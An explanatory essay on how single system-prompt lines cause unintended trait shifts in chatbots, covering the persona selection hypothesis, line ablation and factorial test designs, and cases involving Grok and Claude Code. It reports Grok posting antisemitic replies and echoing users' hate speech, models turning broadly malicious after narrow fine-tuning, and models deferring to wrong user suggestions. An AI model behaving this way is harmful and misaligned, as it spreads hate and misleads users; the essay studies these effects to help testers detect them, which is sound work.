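# Measuring off-target trait shifts caused by single instruction changes

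## What an off-target trait shift is and why one line might cause it

An off-target trait shift is a change in a chatbot's behavior that the author of an instruction did not intend. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies that build products on these models control them largely through instructions in ordinary prose, which they revise often, sometimes by a single line. A line about tone may also change how careful or honest the answers are, and its author may not find out until users complain.

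### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to set how the model behaves. Anthropic uses one in the web and mobile apps for its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies recent facts, such as the names of the company's current products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic revises it periodically.

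Users seldom see this text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions from OpenAI and developers above those from users, and notes that users may not know such messages exist. A developer who adds one line may not know the rest of the prompt either. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which the model's maker writes the first layer of the system prompt and other companies append their own layers without seeing what the rest have written.

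Software converts the conversation into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers showing where the system prompt, the user's message and the reply begin. The model then continues the sequence. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* gives an example with a one-line system prompt describing a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the reply explains in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. The model received both the pirate line and the question as earlier tokens in the same sequence.

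Each new token depends on the tokens before it, and the application puts the same system prompt at the start of every input. A line about tone is therefore still in the input when someone asks about a drug dose, and it can affect the answer. In one example from *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025), a small open model answered in the role of Jack Sparrow when given a full system prompt, but like a generic explainer of movies when the prompt was removed.

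### Traits, targets and side effects

A trait is a tendency that shows across many answers, such as flattery, caution or hostility, and that an evaluator can score. One rude reply does not make a trait. The target trait is the one the author of an instruction wants to change, and an off-target shift is a change in any other. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, call such changes spillover and define them as a difference from a baseline. For a one-line prompt edit the same idea comes to this, leaving aside how to scale the scores:

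shift in trait B = average score for B with the line − average score for B without it

The number measures the line's intended effect if B is the target trait, and a side effect if B is any other trait. The scores usually come from a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. Hunter and colleagues used a judge that gave scores from 0 to 100.

Suppose a developer thinks a customer-service chatbot pads its answers, so they add the line "Be direct and blunt" to its instructions. The target trait is directness, and the answers get shorter. But the chatbot also starts telling customers that their questions are silly, and stops warning them that opening the box voids the refund. It has become more hostile and less careful, though the line mentions neither trait.

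The example is invented, but a real study used a similar instruction. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes an instruction to be direct and blunt without concern for courtesy in a list with instructions to be impatient, dismissive and condescending, all meant to produce impolite answers. Rudeness was the target there, but for the customer-service developer it would be a side effect. Because whether a shift counts as off-target depends on what the instruction's author intended, a tester has to write the target down before looking at any results.

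*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) measured a similar effect in chatbots for emotional well-being, comparing a baseline system prompt with a moderately supportive one and a strongly validating one. Under the strongly validating prompt, all four safety-related ratings fell, and the average for ethical safety went from 1.44 to 1.06. Overall safety under the moderate prompt did not differ detectably from the baseline. The size of the side effect therefore depended on how strongly supportive the prompt was, and it varied widely between models.

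Developers have reason to care which traits shift. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) allows implicit cues to change tone and style, but requires an explicit instruction to override truthfulness and objectivity, which should not "quietly drift based on vibes." An instruction to be blunt that also made answers less accurate would cause that kind of drift. A worse public case occurred in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages soon after a change to its instructions.

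### The implied-persona hypothesis

One possible reason a request for bluntness affects hostility is that the request implies a whole persona. A model trained on human text has learned what blunt speakers are like, so its output picks up their other traits along with their bluntness.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, sets out a version of this idea and credits the underlying idea to earlier writers. In this account, a model first learns to predict text during pre-training. Much of that text consists of people talking, arguing and acting, and predicting it well requires some representation of who is speaking. Post-training then uses example dialogues to refine one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model produces when a user types a question.

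*The persona selection model* formalizes this in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas. Each training example then counts as evidence, adding weight to characters who would have given that response and removing it from those who would not. The result is still a distribution, so text supplied at runtime, such as a system prompt, can narrow it further. Most of the evidence that Marks and colleagues collect concerns training, however, and applying their account to one line of a prompt depends heavily on the claim that runtime text also narrows the distribution.

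On this account, the effect of training a model to give response y to prompt x depends on what sort of character would say y in response to x. Models that learn to write insecure code sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people, which fits the account because a person who plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious. One model trained on archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states.

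A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the same logic could work for a prompt. By Bayes' rule, a persona's weight after the line is added is proportional to its weight before, multiplied by the chance that the persona would answer the way the line requires.

| Persona | Weight before | Chance of blunt answers | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous expert | 90% | 0.05 | 33% |
| Brisk but kind expert | 6% | 0.90 | 40% |
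| Irritable expert | 4% | 0.90 | 27% |

The probability of the irritable expert rises from 4% to 27%, and hostility rises with it, although nothing in the line refers to hostility. The size of the increase depends on how many of the blunt speakers in the model's distribution are also irritable. If nearly all of them were brisk but kind, the same line would barely raise hostility.

Marks and colleagues cite in their support a finding that the broad malice does not appear when researchers train a model on the same insecure code but have the user's prompt openly ask for it. Writing bad code on request is weak evidence of a person's character. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. But a system prompt is also a request, and a courteous expert can be blunt when told to be. If the first row of the table is also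 0.90, the weights after the line are still 90%, 6% and 4%. The hypothesis therefore does not settle how large the side effect should be. That depends on whether the line works as a description of the speaker or as a request that any speaker might honor, and "You are a blunt person" and "Answer bluntly" might differ in this respect.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some evidence that a prompt can select a character along with its unrelated habits. Researchers trained models on stories in which competing types of character had different arbitrary habits. When told not to do something, one type would mention bees and the other crows. When a system prompt made the assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters had more influence on it. Bees and crows have no connection in meaning with sarcasm, so the result favors the persona account, though the shared phrasing of sarcastic passages could have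 caused some of the effect.

### What would count for and against it

If the hypothesis is right, traits that go together in people will shift together in the model. The bluntness line should raise hostility, and perhaps impatience, but not traits unrelated to bluntness in people. Testing this requires more than showing that a prompt can move a trait. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) makes this point with HEXACO, a questionnaire that describes human personality on six dimensions. Instructions to be high or low on a dimension moved the models' scores in the right direction every time, but this does not show whether the dimensions are related to each other as they are in people. Hunter and colleagues, who have measured such correlations, judge the persona selection model directionally correct but far from exhaustive.

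If any added text produced the same shift, that would count against the irritable persona explanation. For example, if a harmless line about office hours, of the same length, raised hostility as much as the bluntness line does, we wouldn't need an irritable persona to explain the increase. This is possible in training, where Hunter and colleagues found that traits shifted even when they trained models on examples that weren't meant to bring out any particular trait.

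Shifts that follow surface style would also count against it. Blunt answers are short and leave less room for warnings, so a judge model could rate a model as less careful even if its character hadn't changed. Style alone can also alter performance. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the tone of the user's prompt while keeping its meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about 3% better with neutral wording than with rude wording, partly because it rechecked the answer options more often, while on GPT-5-nano the rude prompt came close to the best result. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training. They found that internal features tied to sarcasm and manipulation controlled the harmful behavior, but that training on text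 with villainous content was not enough to induce it. The structure or phrasing of the responses was also important.

Measuring a model's activations does not by itself separate these explanations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in a series of stages called layers. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) ran 100 questions through 17 models with and without each of 20 short system prompts. It counted a layer as altered when the similarity of its activations to those from the run without a prompt fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona altered 50.3% of layers on average, while safety instructions altered 7.3%, even though they were slightly longer. A short line about character can therefore change activations in many layers, which fits the persona account. But instructions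 about output format also altered 44.5% of layers, even though a request for a particular layout doesn't suggest a temperament.

The persona account is also hard to falsify. Marks and colleagues accept that behavior unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against it, but they attribute several odd failures, such as a model contradicting itself about 3 + 5, to a limited model portraying its character badly. They may be right, but this kind of explanation could be made to fit almost any result afterwards. A fair test therefore needs a list, made beforehand, of which traits should change and which should stay the same.

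### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

Evidence on these questions comes from three ways of changing a model's behavior. A prompt edit changes only the input, so deleting the line restores the old behavior in the next conversation. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. This changes its weights, the stored numbers that training sets, so the effects remain when the prompt is gone. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it is writing, without changing the prompt or the weights.

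Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built such directions by running a model on prompts that call for a behavior and on prompts that call for its opposite or for something neutral, then taking the difference between the average activations. On the open model Llama 3.1 8B, steering and prompting produced personality traits about equally well, scoring 90.8 and 87.9 out of 100. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for a prompt. Steering also made the answers less relevant to the question, with an average relevance of 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models in the comparison. An apparent side effect of steering may therefore be just a loss of quality, which a one-line prompt edit is much less likely to cause.

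The methods change different parts of the invented table. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that examples in a prompt change a model's output through the likelihood (the column of chances), whereas steering changes the prior (the column of weights before any evidence). Fine-tuning can do something the table has no column for. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that after training on harmful data, models answering questionnaires in character chose extreme ratings more often and gave more varied answers when they repeated a question in the same role, as if the table's rows had become less distinct.

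Hunter and colleagues raised the same traits by system prompt and by fine-tuning, so they could check how well results carry over from one method to the other. The two patterns of side effects had a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. A fine-tuning result is therefore a reasonable hint about what a prompt line might do, but it cannot replace testing the line. They add that the persona selection model does not explain why the choice of method should matter.

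## What line-by-line tests found after three public prompt changes

A line ablation removes one line from a prompt and measures what changes, which is the most direct way to learn what that line does. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) observe in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that developers rarely report any systematic evaluation of how their system prompts affect behavior. But xAI and Anthropic each described ablations after a prompt change had gone wrong in public, and The New York Times independently tested a series of Grok's old prompts.

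### Grok's three "operative" lines

Grok replies on the social network X when a user tags it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which had added outdated instructions to the bot's input. The company switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, after the instructions had been live for about 16 hours.

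xAI's account, which the web page *groks instructies* reposts in full, lists 11 attached lines. Several look harmless, such as a line telling Grok to reply in the language of the post. xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines as operative:

- Grok tells it like it is and is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
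- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to sometimes ignore its core values to be engaging, and certain prompts could draw out unethical or controversial opinions. xAI said the lines also led Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in the same thread, including hate speech. It particularly blamed the instruction about tone, which it said made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

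In August 2025, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, according to Jewish Insider. If so, the cause was the text the model received. Outsiders usually can't establish that much about why a chatbot misbehaved.

But xAI published no effect sizes. It did not say what share of replies were hateful with and without each line, how many replies it examined, or how it scored them. Jewish Insider's report of Lim's letter doesn't include these figures either. The word "operative" is also unclear. It could mean that the three lines produced hateful replies only in combination, so that removing any one of them stopped those replies, or that each line produced some hateful replies by itself.

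The 11 lines also weren't the only new text. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the outburst to that line, which xAI removed on July 8. Fortune (2025) described another instruction, to treat media viewpoints as biased. xAI's later account lists neither among the operative lines. The timing supports that account, since the weekend changes had been in place for days and the outburst came within hours of the July 7 update. xAI also put a similar permission for politically incorrect answers back into the prompt on July 12, so its staff presumably did not think it was the main cause. Still, xAI has not published a test of the outdated lines without the weekend's lines, and the hateful posts may have depended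 on both sets.

The thread around each post mattered as well, because the effect of an instruction to match a post's tone depends on what people are posting. A tester who sent Grok polite, isolated questions might have found nothing wrong. After deleting the lines, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. This was a sensible check on the fix, but it covered only failures xAI already knew about. The effect of threads also makes it hard to estimate from the public record how often the bot replied badly. xAI said it disabled the bot because of increased abusive use, so by that afternoon more people than usual were probably trying to provoke it.

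This weakens the incident as evidence for the implied-persona hypothesis. The line about not being afraid to offend could well imply an unpleasant persona, but the other two lines encourage imitation, and a bot can copy the tone of extremist posts without having an extremist persona. Copying may not explain everything, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. It would help to know how Grok behaved with only the line about offending people, in threads without hateful content. xAI may have run that test, but it has not published the result.

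### A length limit in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In early 2026 Anthropic was preparing the tool for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. Engineers therefore added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls (the points where it runs a command or opens a file) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail.

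Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and saw no drop in scores on the chosen evaluations, then shipped it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers ran more ablations on a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. Scores on one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

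The new model and the new line reached users on the same day, so comparing user experience before and after April 16 would have mixed up their effects. An ablation separates them by testing the same model with and without the line. The drop also appeared on Opus 4.6, so the problem was not limited to the new model.

Anthropic did not name the evaluation, say how many tasks it contained, or say how often the engineers repeated them. It is unclear whether 3% means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. On a 100-task test, a three-point drop would amount to three tasks. Anthropic also did not publish the results of the other evaluations in the broader set. If it ran twenty and only one score fell, chance would be a plausible explanation, although the similar result on two models makes it less likely.

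It is also unclear how much of the harm came from this line alone. Anthropic writes that the line had an "outsized effect on intelligence", but also that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Both can be true if the length limit was the most harmful of several edits. The 3% figure therefore applies to the line within that particular prompt, and the same line might do more or less damage in another.

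User complaints can't settle this because they had been coming in for about six weeks, while the length limit was live for only four days. Anthropic traced the earlier complaints to two other changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, and a bug introduced on March 26 kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic had fixed both by April 10, before the length limit shipped.

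InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also cites evidence from two users. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The logs record real use, but several things changed during those weeks, so they cannot show how much the length limit contributed. A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic's announced revert, wrote a script to counteract them, and got better output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five problems at once, including guidance not to reread files, so the improvement is weak evidence about any one instruction.

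Anthropic measured a loss in coding quality. It did not report scoring traits such as hostility or carefulness, and there is no sign that Claude took on a terser, less conscientious character. A simpler explanation is that the model works through part of a problem in the text between tool calls, and a 25-word limit leaves less room for this. Anthropic's remark about verbosity and hard problems suggests this, although the company hasn't published a test of it. The distinction hardly matters to users, since an instruction meant to shorten the text also made the code worse.

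### Rebuilding old versions of Grok

Outsiders can sometimes run their own comparisons. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and programmers can send text to the model through an API, which bypasses the consumer app. In 2025 The New York Times used both to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters applied the prompts xAI had used at various dates and asked 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions, and WBUR (2025) describes the study as covering thousands of answers.

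By July 11, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. The Decoder's summary says that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which is a different claim because an answer can move left and still be right of center.

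The Decoder and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* give enough detail to follow some of the steps.

| Prompt version (2025) | What had changed in the prompt | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Starting point | Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| July 6 | Permission to be politically incorrect | It associated the left with more violent incidents |
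| Just after the July 8 incident | Permission withdrawn | Answers overall shifted markedly to the left |
| July 11 | New lines on acting independently and not blindly trusting mainstream media | Answers moved right again |

The leftward swing after the incident is the closest thing in this series to a line ablation. Excerpts from xAI's public change log, reproduced by Neumann and colleagues, date the deletion of the politically incorrect line to July 9. If xAI changed nothing else in that version, the swing measures the effect of deleting that line. But the excerpts may omit other edits made at the same time, and several lines did change together on July 11. The dates are also uncertain, which limits how accurately anyone can reconstruct which prompt was running when. The change log has the permission returning on July 12, whereas The Decoder puts its return on July 15.

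The main strength of the Times's test is that it can keep the model the same while the prompt varies. If answers then differ more between prompts than between repeated runs of one prompt, the prompt text is responsible. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This comparison removes all the instructions at once, so it supports the claim that the prompt as a whole shifts Grok's politics but does not show which line is responsible.

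The tests also can't establish what xAI wanted, so we can't say which of the shifts were off-target. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said he would fix it, and the new answer was low fertility rates. The shifts to the right may therefore have been intended, but the shifts to the left on social issues probably weren't. The leftward shifts also don't fit the simplest persona explanation, that the new lines call up a conventional American conservative, because Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination should then have moved to the right, as its economic answers did. One could say that the lines suggested a libertarian instead, but that would be choosing the persona after seeing the results.

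A replayed prompt leaves out much of what the live product received, including web search results. xAI said that searches had affected some of Grok 4's answers. According to its statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Grok 4 searched the internet when asked its surname and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The same prompt could produce a different answer once the search results had changed.

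Some prompts are never published. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and Kröger and Barkett (2025) note in *Don't Change My View* that the modified prompt behind this was never released. xAI blamed the July outburst on lines that came in through a software update, so testing only the published prompt would presumably have missed them too.

Kröger and Barkett propose detecting hidden changes from the answers themselves. An auditor asks a fixed set of questions several times, then does the same again later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages each batch, and calculates how similar the two averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something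 has changed.

On Grok 4's published prompt, the test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the researchers had edited the prompt and none of the 13 in which they hadn't. But all 37 used the same edit, which gave Grok a conservative Christian worldview, and smaller edits might be harder to catch. The test can also flag a mere typing error in a system prompt, so a flag does not mean that the model's views have changed. Sensitivity to small differences in wording also makes xAI's ablation harder to repeat, because xAI's statement gives one of the three operative lines in two slightly different versions.

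The choice of score can also hide a change. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The scripted users first revealed their politics, and a judge model scored Grok's position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the average changed little between versions, from 5.10 to 4.72. But among the answers that took a position, Grok 3's roughly matched the user's politics on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals.

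That comparison covers a whole new release, so it cannot show whether a prompt line, new training or something else was responsible. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. Outsiders who want to study a prompt change therefore need to collect answers while the old version is still running.

### Testing after release

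In all three cases, the tests that found the effect were run, or became broad enough to find it, only after the prompt had reached users. The Times could test each prompt only after xAI had published and used it. xAI said it tested before releases, including by trying the bot's prompt against the range of personas found on X, but the outdated lines seem to have bypassed those checks. In July 2025, senators asked the company what testing it completes before an update goes public and whether any of it covers antisemitism (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

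Anthropic tested the line that caused the drop for several weeks before release, but missed it because the set of evaluations was too narrow. Anthropic then found the drop with a wider set and removed the line within four days of release. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's prompt.

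## Building the comparison: adding or removing one line

To catch a side effect before release, a tester needs two versions of the prompt that differ by one line. Most of the work is keeping everything else the same. It also isn't obvious which two versions to compare, because a line's effect can depend on the lines around it.

### The effect of one line

The effect of a line L on a trait is, as before, the average score with L minus the average score without it. Both averages cover the same test prompts. The model version, the tools, the rest of the prompt and the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each token, also stay fixed. The result holds for one particular setup, and a different model or a different surrounding prompt may give another. The procedure has six steps:

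1. Write down the target trait and the traits that should not change.
2. Record the exact model version and settings.
3. Save both prompts and check with software that they differ only in L.
4. Send every test prompt to both versions several times, alternating between them.
5. Score the answers without telling the judge model which version produced them.
6. Subtract the two scores for each test prompt, then average the differences.

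Alternating between the two sets of instructions matters because providers sometimes update a model without changing its version name (Commey, 2026, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*). If that happens partway through, the update affects both sets about equally. Subtracting within each test prompt helps because some prompts draw hostile answers whatever the instructions are.

The tester also has to check that the line had its intended effect. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, kept each question fixed and changed only the opening instruction, which asked for either the right answer or a wrong one. When asked for a wrong answer, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still gave the right one to about 96% of the reading questions it could solve, compared with about 4% for the 27-billion-parameter model. A small model can therefore show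 no side effects because it ignores the line.

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for off-target shifts by having models play a user who either liked or disliked risk. Some questions concerned risk, such as whether to take on a region with variable or stable sales. Others were unrelated, such as whether to use a bright orange or a gray phone case. A selective instruction would change only the risk answers. In all 13 models, changing only the risk preference also changed unrelated choices.

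If a line makes replies to complaints harsher and replies to greetings warmer, the two changes can cancel out in an average. Ren and colleagues therefore measured the size of the change for each question separately, regardless of direction, and counted a question as affected if the choice probabilities moved by more than 0.15. They used open models, which give exact probabilities, so sampling noise didn't affect the measurement. With sampled answers, random variation makes the average size of the change positive even when the line has no effect, so a tester would have to compare it with the average size of the change between repeated runs of the same prompt.

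### Adding, removing and crossing lines

Testers commonly choose the prompt versions in one of three ways. In an addition test, the tester adds the new line to the old prompt. In a line ablation, the tester starts from the full new prompt and removes each line in turn. In a factorial design, the tester makes a version for every combination of included and omitted lines.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot is about to get two new lines, one telling it to be blunt and one telling it to match the customer's tone. The table gives invented figures for the share of hostile answers under each combination.

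| | No tone-matching line | Tone-matching line |
|---|---|---|
| No bluntness line | 1% | 2% |
| Bluntness line | 2% | 12% |

Adding either line to the old prompt raises hostility by 1 point. Removing either line from the full prompt lowers it by 10 points. If the two effects simply added up, the full prompt would produce 3% hostile answers: the original 1%, plus 1 point for each line. It produces 12%, and the extra 9 points are the interaction:

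interaction = 12 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 9 points

One plausible reason is that the tone-matching line makes the chatbot copy the tone of angry messages, while the bluntness line removes the politeness that would have softened its replies.

Each single-line test correctly measures the effect of adding that line to the old prompt, but the effect may change when other lines are present. If two teams each test their own line against the old prompt, both see a 1-point rise in hostility and both may ship. If they do, users get a rate of 12%. The ablation can lead to the opposite error, because it appears to attribute 10 points to each line, or 20 in total, when hostility rose by only 11. A manager who reads it that way might delete both lines, although deleting either would bring the rate back to 2%.

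Ablation can also miss a problem completely. Suppose either line alone produced 12% hostile answers, and both together also produced 12%. Removing one line would change nothing because the other would remain, so a tester who removed each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither causes hostility. This is why the ambiguity in xAI's word "operative" matters.

The factorial design gives the effect of each line with and without the other, and the average of those two effects. In the invented table, the bluntness line adds 1 point without the tone-matching line and 10 points with it, for an average of 5.5. The tone-matching line has the same average, and the two averages add up to the full rise of 11 points. The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Analysts often work with odds instead of percentages and assume that each line multiplies the odds of a hostile answer. The expected rate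 with both lines is then about 4% rather than 3%. The 12% in the table is still far above that, but a smaller interaction could disappear when the scale changes.

### When a factorial design is affordable

Removing each of k lines in turn takes k + 1 versions of the prompt, including the original, while testing every combination (a full factorial) takes 2ᵏ. A full factorial needs four versions for two lines and 2,048 for the 11 lines that xAI listed after Grok's outburst. At 2,500 answers per version, perhaps from 500 test prompts with five repeats, that comes to 10,000 answers for two lines and about 5 million for 11. So it makes sense to test combinations of only the lines that change in the same release, plus one or two existing lines likely to interact with them, such as those about tone or character.

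An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a full factorial design to test all 32 combinations of five prompt factors on six models and about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The system prompt prioritized either accuracy or making the user feel satisfied and agreed with. Each of the other four factors was a passage that was either included in the user's message or left out. These passages demanded obedience, insulted the model's ability, made approval conditional on the answer, and told the model to ignore outside facts. The team measured deference by suggesting a wrong answer in the user's message and having a judge model record whether the tested model gave in.

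The agreeable system prompt lowered accuracy and raised deference in all six models, though the rise in deference in Qwen3-Max was not statistically clear. In the three open Qwen3 models, the factors' effects on deference were roughly additive on the log-odds scale, where zero means no effect. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect of one user passage depended on the system prompt. Telling the model to ignore outside facts had an average coefficient of only +0.10, but its interaction with the system prompt was −0.54. The passage pushed the model toward the wrong suggestion under the accuracy prompt (+0.64) and away from it under the agreeable prompt (−0.43). A tester with only one system prompt would have found one of these effects and might have assumed it was general. An and colleagues did not estimate interactions among the four user passages.

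When there are too many lines to test every combination, a screening design tests a balanced selection. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 candidate lines, such as "Think through this step by step", for a math prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained exactly three of the lines, which allows 455 combinations. Each design tested 21 of these on 200 problems each, for a total of 4,200 answers per design. A pilot required another 800 answers, testing a prompt with no added lines and then each line alone on 50 problems each.

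All three designs that used the pilot results to tune the selection identified the same two strongly harmful lines, one about setting up equations and one about organizing the information in a table. Xie and colleagues then checked the rankings on new problems. For eight of the nine designs they compared, a prompt with the three lowest-ranked lines cut accuracy by 4 to 7 points. Helpful lines were harder to identify, and the best prompt built from them gained only 1.8 points (standard error 1.6). This is encouraging for testers looking for side effects, who mainly need to find large harms.

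But the screen can't detect the kind of interaction shown in the invented table. Fifteen lines form 105 pairs, and 21 prompts with three lines each contain at most 63, so at least 42 pairs never appeared together. Xie and colleagues note that prompt components can strengthen or cancel each other, but their analysis estimates only the separate effect of each line. A tester could use a screen to pick out three or four suspicious lines and then test every combination of them.

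### Control lines

Even with everything else fixed, the versions with and without L differ in several ways. One has more text, it contains one particular wording, and the text after L sits further along. Control lines separate these explanations. For a four-word instruction to be blunt, a tester might use the following:

| Comparison | Example | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral line | "Offices open on weekdays." | Any added text of this length has the same effect |
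| Paraphrase | "Speak plainly and frankly." | The effect comes from one choice of words |
| Different position | "Be direct and blunt." at the end instead of the start | The effect depends on where the line sits |
| Opposite request | "Be gentle and tactful." | Any instruction about tone has the same effect |

The neutral-line control matters most, particularly for ablations. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out that deleting a word also shifts every later token to a new position. Replacing the line with a neutral one of equal length largely avoids this problem, and the tester can then subtract the neutral line's effect. If the bluntness line raises hostility by 5 points and the neutral office-hours line raises it by 2, about 3 points are due to the request for bluntness.

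The length of added text sometimes matters very little. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), researchers gave two models that read both images and text either persuasive misinformation or neutral paragraphs of the same length. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with the neutral paragraphs and fell much further with the misinformation. But a tester can't assume in advance that length won't matter. For studies of how added examples change a model's internal activity, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a control made of random text, and warns that without one an apparent relationship may be an artifact or even the reverse of the real one.

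A completely neutral line is hard to write. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a reminder that asked only for a clear, properly formatted answer and was about as long as the one under study. This reminder did not reproduce the main effect, but it did change internal features related to structure and instructions. Similarly, a line about office hours could make a chatbot sound more like a receptionist. Using several unrelated neutral lines is safer than using one, because the differences in their effects show how much an arbitrary line matters.

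A tester can also weaken the line instead of removing it. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) ablated an instruction by deleting it, replacing it with a sentence described as background only, turning it into an optional suggestion, or replacing it with a related note that required nothing. If an optional version of the bluntness line, such as "you may be blunt if it seems useful", raises hostility as much as the command does, the mention of bluntness may be enough to cause the increase.

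Testing paraphrases of an instruction shows whether a result depends on one phrasing. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared six wordings of logically related instructions about an exact count. One wording with "avoid" reduced compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive wording, while another with "avoid" hardly changed it. A tester who tried only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the word. Farajidizaji and Raina used three wordings of every instruction and found that the choice of wording mattered most in models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which were in transition between ignoring the unusual request and following it.

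The paraphrases have to keep the original meaning, so they need checking. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model rewrote 285 test questions, and two other models independently compared each rewrite with the original. They accepted 262, and on these the researchers found no statistically reliable shift in the four models they tested. The same procedure would work for instructions. "Answer bluntly" and "You are a blunt person" should be tested as separate lines rather than treated as paraphrases, because the implied-persona hypothesis gives a reason to expect different side effects from them.

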